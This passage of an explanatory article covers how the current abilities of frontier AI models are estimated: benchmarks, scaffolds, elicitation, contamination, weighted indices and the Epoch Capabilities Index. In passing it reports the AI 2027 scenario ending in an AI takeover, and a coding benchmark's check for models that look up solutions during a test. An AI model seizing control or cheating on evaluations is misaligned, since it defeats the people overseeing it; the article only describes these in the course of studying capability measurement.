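# Nowcasting AI capabilities: how the present abilities of frontier models are tracked, and what the results are used for

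## What nowcasting AI capabilities means

Nowcasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems can do today, or at a date very near today. A *capability nowcast* is such an estimate together with its uncertainty. Most capability nowcasts concern *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given date. These nowcasts are based on test scores, published results, records of real use and the opinions of people who work closely with the models.

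The present abilities of AI models have to be estimated because using a chatbot for an afternoon reveals only a tiny part of what the model can do. Some tests cover more, but their questions stop being hard as models improve, and their results depend on how the tester runs the model. Companies also don't release some of their strongest models.

### From the weather to GDP

The word "nowcasting" combines "now" and "forecasting" and comes from meteorology. In 1981 Keith Browning defined it as a detailed description of the current weather plus a prediction of how it will change over a few hours, according to *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019), a summary of advice from the World Meteorological Organization. A working group of the organization later set the limit at six hours ahead. The methods can be quite crude. Software picks out a storm on the latest radar image, finds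 the same storm on earlier images, works out its speed and direction, and moves it forward along that line. Forecasters can check the prediction the same day. They accept crude methods because full physical models of the atmosphere take too long to run when a warning has to go out within minutes.

Economists borrowed the word "nowcasting" from meteorology because they can't observe the present state of the economy directly. The New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016), a post introducing the bank's own nowcast, notes that anyone can see today's weather by looking outside, but not gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In the United States and Britain, the first official GDP figure for a quarter appears about a month after the quarter ends, and in the euro area two or three weeks later than that, according to Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting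 and the real-time data flow*. Because last quarter's figure may still be missing, economic nowcasting covers the very recent past as well as the present.

Meanwhile other numbers keep coming out: factory output, employment, business surveys. A nowcasting model produces an expected value for each of them. Economists call the gap between the actual and the expected value *news*, and the model adjusts its GDP estimate by the news times a weight:

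revised nowcast = old nowcast + weight × (actual value − expected value)

Suppose the nowcast for this quarter's growth is 2.0%, and an indicator of industrial output with a weight of 0.5 in the model comes in 0.3 points above expectation. The nowcast rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points, to 2.15%. Real adjustments can be far smaller. When US employers were reported to have added 215,000 jobs in March 2016, against an expected 184,600, the New York Fed raised its growth estimate by 0.003 points. An indicator's weight depends on how closely it follows GDP and how early it comes out. Bańbura and colleagues report that surveys matter a great deal early in a quarter, when hardly any production data exist.

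A nowcast can be checked once the official figure is published. On 25 November 2026 the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), an estimate that the bank updates several times a month, put GDP growth in the current quarter at 2.9%. Nobody knows yet whether that is right, but from 2011 to mid-2025 the model's final estimates missed the first official figure by 0.77 percentage points on average, by the Atlanta Fed's own count. Some misses are much larger. For the last quarter of 2025, the final estimate was 3.0% and the official figure was 1.4%, as investingLive (2026) reported.

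The official figure for GDP growth is itself an estimate, and it gets revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). By late November it had raised that to 4.3% (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, 2026). Still, GDP growth has an agreed definition, an agency responsible for measuring it and a publication date.

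No agency will announce next month how capable the best AI models were in December 2026, and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring capability. So people have to judge a capability nowcast in other ways. They can check whether tests built by different groups give similar results, and whether the estimate predicts results on tasks that weren't used to produce it. If the nowcast is a guess about an unreleased model, they can check it once the model is released. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that no public model can do a particular task.

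AI capability is probably less like GDP than like the unobserved "state of the economy" that many nowcasting models infer from dozens of data series. Statisticians never publish a figure for either one, but economists can check their estimates of the economy's state by how well they predict GDP. AI has no comparable check, because every available measure is another imperfect indicator.

### Nowcasts, forecasts, scenarios and nearcasts

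A nowcast is a claim about models that already exist. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, presented evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They concluded that these abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A better test could overturn their assessment of these models straight away.

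A *trend forecast* fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to a later date. The best-known curve comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and tracks the *time horizon* of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the best model today had a horizon of one hour and that pace held, the horizon a year from now would be 2^(12/7) hours, or about 3.3. The one-hour figure is a nowcast, while the 3.3-hour figure is a forecast because it assumes that the past trend continues.

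CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls this kind of extrapolation "first-order" forecasting. A simpler "zeroth-order" forecast assumes that tomorrow will look much like today. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, which means fitting a method to earlier data and checking it against what came later.

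One chart often shows both a nowcast and a trend. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a *composite index* that combines each model's results on several benchmarks into one number. That number is a nowcast, an estimate of what the model can do. The leading number has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is a trend. Someone may accept the numbers but doubt that the rise will continue.

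The difference affected a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who is now at METR. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a possible recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, with ten months of the year left, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The new measurement was "news" in the sense of the GDP example, but Cotra had to judge how much weight to give it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also revised their predictions in 2026, partly because of newly measured models.

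*Scenario writing* tells a story in which one event leads to another, instead of drawing a single curve. *AI 2027*, by AI Futures Project director Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts in 2025, then the present, and runs to artificial general intelligence by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Writing a scenario requires spelling out how governments, companies and machines would react to each other, which drawing a trend line does not. But a long chain of particular events is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies the form to the present in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which offers best guesses about the state of AI as "a scenario forecast, but for the present".

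Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, modelled the word *nearcasting* on nowcasting, but it is a different exercise. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and then asks what people should do about it. Karnofsky's example is an invented company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build such a system within a year or so, using methods like today's. They could hold it back for six to 24 months to make it safer, and Karnofsky asks what they should do with that time. He does not predict that events will go this way. The scenario implies a very fast jump from an ordinary world to a transformed one, and he says reality will probably differ on that point. Because a nearcast assumes a world like today's for simplicity, a new test result does little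 to confirm or refute it. Critics have to challenge the reasoning about Magma or the choice to assume so familiar a world.

### What goes into a test score

Most nowcasts rely on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers run the same benchmark on many models to compare them.

Nowcasting AI capabilities requires choosing which models to test. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that "frontier AI" has no agreed definition. Some definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones of the day, as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit do. Others also require that the model could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The comparative definition suits nowcasting better, because it keeps up with new models and doesn't require deciding beforehand whether a model is dangerous. It still leaves open whether unreleased models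 count, and outside testers can usually run only the public ones.

A tester who wants to know how well a new model repairs faulty software might use a benchmark of 100 faults. Because a language model on its own only produces text, the tester connects it to a *scaffold*, software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. The tester also sets an *inference budget*, the computing effort, time or money that the model may use on each fault. The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show its full ability by rewording the instructions, adding tools, or allowing more attempts and more time to think. Finally, a judge, which may be a program, a human expert or another AI model, marks the repairs.

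All of this affects the result. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, puts it into an equation. In simplified form it reads:

observed score = f(model's ability, test and its version, way of running the model, inference budget, judge) + error

Costa offers this equation as a way to make assumptions visible and does not try to estimate all its terms. The tester observes the left-hand side, but the nowcaster wants to know the first term in the brackets. If a published score climbs from 60% to 70% between March and June, the model may have become more able, or the tester may have doubled the budget, written a better scaffold, or switched to a new version of the test that leaves out broken questions. Replacing the AI model that marks the answers can also change the score, and Costa cites research in which this happened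 with the same set of answers.

The error term covers chance. If the model repairs 70 of the 100 faults, a different 100 faults of the same kind would have given a slightly different number. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 61% to 79%, and a rival model that repairs 74% may well be no better.

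Other mistakes do not average out with more questions. Weak elicitation produces a score below what the model could achieve, so the nowcast is too low. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the score because the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. A single score does not show whether either problem has occurred.

Then there is *saturation*, the state in which leading models score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. Its effect on a nowcast is worse than it looks, and a little algebra shows why. Let θ stand for a model's ability, and suppose the share of tasks it solves follows the S-shaped curve

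Y = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is Y(1 − Y), and dividing an error in the score by the slope gives the error in ability, θ. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 0.05 on its score. The slope at that score is 0.25, so the error in θ is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. For a model that solves 98%, the standard error is only 0.014, but the slope is about 0.02, so the error in θ is about 0.7, three and a half times as large.

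This problem affected METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6. The software tasks were nearly saturated, and the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. The central estimate was enough to cast doubt on a forecast, but the interval is consistent with a model barely better than its predecessor and with one more than ten times as capable by this measure.

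### At best, reliably, and in everyday use

Even a perfect measurement would leave some doubt about what "can do" means. For a mathematical proof, one success is enough. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success, but checking a result often takes less work than producing it. Frontier models worked with human guidance on the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that generating the result took far more resources than verifying it.

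A company that wants a model to process its invoices needs it to be reliable. A model that gets 90% of invoices right gets ten in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). So a model can produce a result that no human has managed and still be a poor choice for unsupervised clerical work. The same model can also have very different time horizons depending on whether they are measured at 50% or 80% success.

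What people use a model for also depends on price, habit, company rules and the work itself, which is seldom a tidy task with a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sides use the same success rate, so a stricter standard of reliability cannot explain the gap. Messier work probably explains much of it. But Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from Epoch AI's index, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its exact size.

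## Benchmark tests and weighted rankings

Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs benchmark tests itself and combines the results in its Intelligence Index, which developers and business buyers follow closely. In October 2026 the company introduced version 5, a weighted average of nine tests in which knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

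| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks (attempts at each) | Private? | Best result, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects that run over several weeks | 15% | 91 (1) | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Elo rating 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office routines across simulated apps | 5% | 657 (1) | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 (5) | No | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
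| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | 132 (3) | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work at a command line | 10% | 66 (3) | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research work at a command line | 15% | 70 (3) | No | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 (5) | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
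| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | 15% | 3,000 (1) | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, net score 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 10% | 1,000 (1) | No | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

The private tests make up 60% of the index. Their questions or answers are unpublished, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

### From a task to a score

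FrontierCode tests whether a model can change a real open-source program well enough that its maintainers would accept the change. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, the model works in a scaffold called Stirrup for up to 500 turns, with a time limit. A grading program then runs hidden tests on the new code, and another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, checks it against a list of criteria. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or if the model looked up the solution. Otherwise it earns partial credit. The company averages the scores from three attempts at each task, then averages the results across all 132 tasks.

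Because of that averaging, the score reflects how well the model does on a typical single attempt. Counting only the best of three attempts would give much higher scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, would become 1 − 0.33³, or 96%, if its attempts were independent. The real figure would be lower because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

Benchmark scores depend on the grading rules as well as the tasks. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task, and each task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass about 34% of the tasks (0.92¹³). The best score, 33%, could therefore come from a model that meets about 92% of the individual criteria.

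AA-Briefcase gives models an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the results are used to calculate the ratings. The judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because a judge may favour work by models from its own family. To convert a rating to a percentage, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to its index score.

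The overall score is the sum of each test's score times its weight. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. This one-point lead is sensitive to the weights. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by four points on HLE-Diamond and lost to it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving HLE-Diamond's 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would cut the lead by 0.10 × (4 + 4) = 0.8 points, nearly all of it. There is no correct set of weights, and a physics laboratory and a law firm would reasonably choose different ones.

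Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, now leads with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, with Gemini 4 Carbon next at 60 and Opus 5.5 now at 59.

### Effort, cost and scaffolds

Those scores are for models at or near their highest setting for effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, one point less than Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum. Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum. Someone with about a dollar to spend per task would do far better with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at $1.27. Effort also matters more on the newer tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rises by 29 points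 from low to maximum effort in version 5, compared with 20 points in version 4.3.

The cost per task depends on the tests as well as the model. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task under version 4.1.1 of the index. Under version 5, it cost $6.24. OpenAI had not changed its price per unit of text, so longer and harder tasks probably explain most of the increase. Claude Fable 5.2 now costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost. Ranking models by score per dollar can therefore produce a very different order from ranking them by score alone.

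Changing the scaffold can have an even bigger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that test abstract reasoning, and every frontier model the ARC Prize Foundation tested at its launch scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the foundation's own scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, according to R&D World. The lower score is better for comparing models, because a common scaffold gives them all the same tools. The higher score is more informative about what GPT-6 Astra can do, because having to restart its reasoning at every step is a handicap that a user could remove.

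Developers also publish scores for their own models. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day. OpenAI also lowered the previous model's rate, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

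Artificial Analysis puts the hallucination rate of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, but this rate measures something different. It covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often the model guesses on them instead of admitting that it does not know. A model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gave 24 wrong answers and declined to answer 16 would have a rate of 24/40, or 60%, although only 24% of its responses were wrong.

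### How a new version changes the gaps

The second version of CritPt, the physics test, has 70 problems. Seven frontier models all solved the same 30 in each of five attempts, so Artificial Analysis leaves those out of the index and scores the other 40. This is a strict standard for calling a problem too easy, because it requires 35 successes in 35 attempts. If every model had a 95% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the problem would meet the standard only about one time in six.

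GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 problems. If it solved all 30 of the others, its score on the full set would be

(30 + 0.72 × 40)/70 = 84%

By the same calculation, Opus 5.5's 61% would become 78%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 11 points to about 6, though their ability at physics is the same in both versions. Dropping the easy problems makes differences between strong models easier to see, but it also removes information about weaker models, which might have failed several of the 30 problems.

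The gap between closed models and *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run, also widened. The best open-weight entry was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind in version 5. That entry was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

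Two tests account for more than half of the 12 points. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Opus 5.5 scored 68% and 59%. Weighted at 10% and 15%, these differences add up to about 6.9 points. Both tests are public, so the move to private tests cannot be the only reason for the wider gap. How far behind the open-weight models are also depends a great deal on the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Kimi had the highest score of any model.

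A new version can also change the order of the models. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In version 5 it scored 57 but placed second, with Fable 5.1 outside the top three. Anyone who compared the two scores over time would conclude that GPT-6 Astra had got worse. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index that puts models from different dates on one scale.

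### Saturated, leaked and faulty questions

Saturation is easy to spot from the scores, and the usual remedy is to replace the test. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped three well-known benchmarks from its index: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The AIME 2025 problems came from a mathematics competition held only the year before. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts only 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The company had put off changes to the index so that people could compare the year's new models on the same tests, which left a saturated test in the index for a while.

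Contamination is harder to detect, because a remembered answer looks the same as one the model worked out. Testers can check for it by comparing results on published and unpublished questions. If a model does much better on the published ones, it has probably seen them before. Private tests avoid much of the problem but not all of it, because testers still have to send the questions to a company's servers to run its model. Keeping the questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

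AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, had private and published questions. In the October revision, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions and others that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. The number of questions fell from 6,000 to 3,000. Scores fell by two points on average, and by 0.6 points for the median model. The drop was small even though removing easy questions also lowers scores, so contamination probably hadn't inflated most models' earlier scores by much.

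A model that can search the web may find the answers online during a test. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase and CritPt without giving the model internet access. On FrontierCode, a program scans the record of each attempt for signs that the model looked up the solution.

Some questions also have wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or broken software. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score 90%, and people might mistake the missing 10% for a real weakness. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions from 2025, needed a long clean-up. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created it, asked researchers for corrections, and the resulting HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions. A later version of Terminal-Bench fixed instructions and software that had made models fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Artificial Analysis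 currently lists SciCode, a test of scientific programming that it removed from the index in October, as "under review".

### Two tests of research judgement

Even a test with no faulty questions may measure something narrower than its name suggests. In 2026, two teams tested AI models' "research taste", roughly the judgement that helps a scientist decide which ideas are worth trying, and got opposing results.

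*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then chooses what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Because Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code for every tested model, their own coding skill should make little difference.

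Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing time that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run, including salary.

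The choice of measure also makes a large difference here. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, the compute multiplier among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When they looked only at the quality of the final result in the same experiments, ignoring how quickly the model got there, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up.

The tasks were also tidier than much real research, because the model could check its progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure that drop precisely, and the experts always had the rule. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions.

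*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in answer to a question about safety. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

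A model gets a pair right when it picks the same proposal as that researcher, so guessing would score about 50%. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at maximum effort and 48% at low effort, plus or minus about ten points. Nearly all the other models scored close to chance.

The same model, Claude Opus 5, was close to chance on TASTE but about level with the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks with the scoring rule visible. On TasteVal it could try an idea, see the result and change course, whereas on TASTE it had to judge a whole project before anyone had started the work. TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it does not test whether the model would pick a problem worth solving.

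The tests also differ in what they reward. TasteVal rewards experiments that work, while TASTE rewards agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. A model with better judgement than the researchers could do badly on TASTE.

Differences of opinion probably aren't the main reason for the low scores, because the models made some mistakes that have nothing to do with opinion. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the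 other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

Carrying out both proposals in each pair would better show whether the models or the researchers had chosen well. But it would require completing dozens of research projects, many of which the researchers thought were not worth doing.

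## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can tell models apart only within a limited range of ability, so a test hard enough for this year's models is usually useless for comparing models from three years ago. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples to show why nobody can follow AI progress for long with one test.

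A weighted average, such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, requires every model to take the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI based on work by Ho and colleagues, can compare two models even if they have no test in common. Its method comes from *item response theory*, which exam designers developed to compare students who took tests of different difficulty.

### One curve for every test

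Ho and colleagues start from a simple assumption. A model's score on a benchmark rises in proportion to its capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that the score stays at 0% or so easy that it stays at 100%. If the changes between these three stretches are gradual, the result is the S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has one number, its capability, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Capability is *latent*, which means that researchers infer it from the scores rather than observe it directly.

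Suppose model A has a capability of 150 and model B has 160. They take an easy test with a difficulty of 120 and a hard one with a difficulty of 155, and both tests have a slope of 0.15.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A (capability 150) | 98.9% | 32% |
| B (capability 160) | 99.8% | 68% |

The same 10-point difference in capability produces a gap of 36 percentage points on the hard test and less than one on the easy test.

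An older model, C, took only the easy test and scored 82%. Running the equation backwards puts C at 130, about 10 points above that test's difficulty. C is therefore 30 points below B, even if B took only the hard test. This comparison depends on knowing the gap in difficulty between the two tests, which has to come from a model that took both. Model A's scores place it 30 points above the easy test and 5 below the hard one, so the hard test is 35 points more difficult.

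But Model A doesn't link the two tests reliably. If bad luck had lowered its score on the easy test from 98.9% to 98%, the estimated distance between the tests would have fallen from 35 points to 31. Models with mid-range scores on both tests link them more reliably.

The slope measures how sharply a test separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing two models of similar strength near that level, while WeirdML covers a wider range of models.

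### Fitting the numbers

For the original paper, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. From these they estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes together, choosing values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. They did not use the models' release dates in the fit, so they did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

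The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers had to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences between them matter. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. In the paper, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. In the public index, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

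The current index uses 41 benchmarks and a different fitting method, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A Bayesian calculation produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the benchmark scores. A model's published score is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The calculation also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The two anchor models have no interval because their published scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

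Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another. The scores therefore get revised, as GDP figures do. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in data that ended in December 2025, but a quarter of a point behind it in the data of September 2026.

The equation's biggest simplification is that it gives each model only one capability number. Anthropic's models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho et al. cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Even so, a single number per model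 accounted for 71% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

### How fast the frontier has moved

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also fits separate indices for particular subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, so the general ranking would have misled a company choosing a coding model.

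Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the group expects of an employee.

A two-point lead is small. On a test whose difficulty matches the models' ability, it means a score about 4 percentage points higher if the test has the same slope as WeirdML, and about 10 higher if it has the same slope as ARC-AGI. Two points is also less than the usual uncertainty. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, but its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and the intervals of several other models covered most of that range.

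The long-term rise is much clearer than the ranking. The current pace of 14 points a year began in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculated that the best score among models without this ability grew by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, without sorting them by type. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend where the lines meet. In the best fit, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for this ratio is 1.3 to 3.1.

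The bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, and its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, a few weeks before them. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the method requires the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. A jump in September 2024 would probably show up as an earlier bend.

Seventeen points are also few for detecting a change of pace. Ho and colleagues found a similar bend in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast. But when they tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes that deserve a closer look. METR's time horizons started growing faster at around the same time, which gives some support for the 2024 change. But Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a single straight line, not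 with a curve that steepens gradually.

### From points to months

A gap of eight points on the index is hard for most people to interpret, so researchers often convert the gap between two models into a *lag*, the length of time the weaker one is behind. The most direct way is to look up when the leading models first reached the weaker model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score at least that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 133 days (4.4 months) behind.

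Another way is to divide the gap by the speed of the frontier. Kimi K3 was 5.15 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5, and at 14 points a year the frontier covers that distance in

5.15/14 × 12 = 4.4 months

The two methods do not always agree this well. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. One possible reason for the difference is that the frontier moves in jumps. The average gap includes the weeks after closed models pull ahead and before the next open-weight model comes out, while a lag measured only at new releases does not.

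A lag can also come from time horizons. If a measure doubles at a steady rate, then

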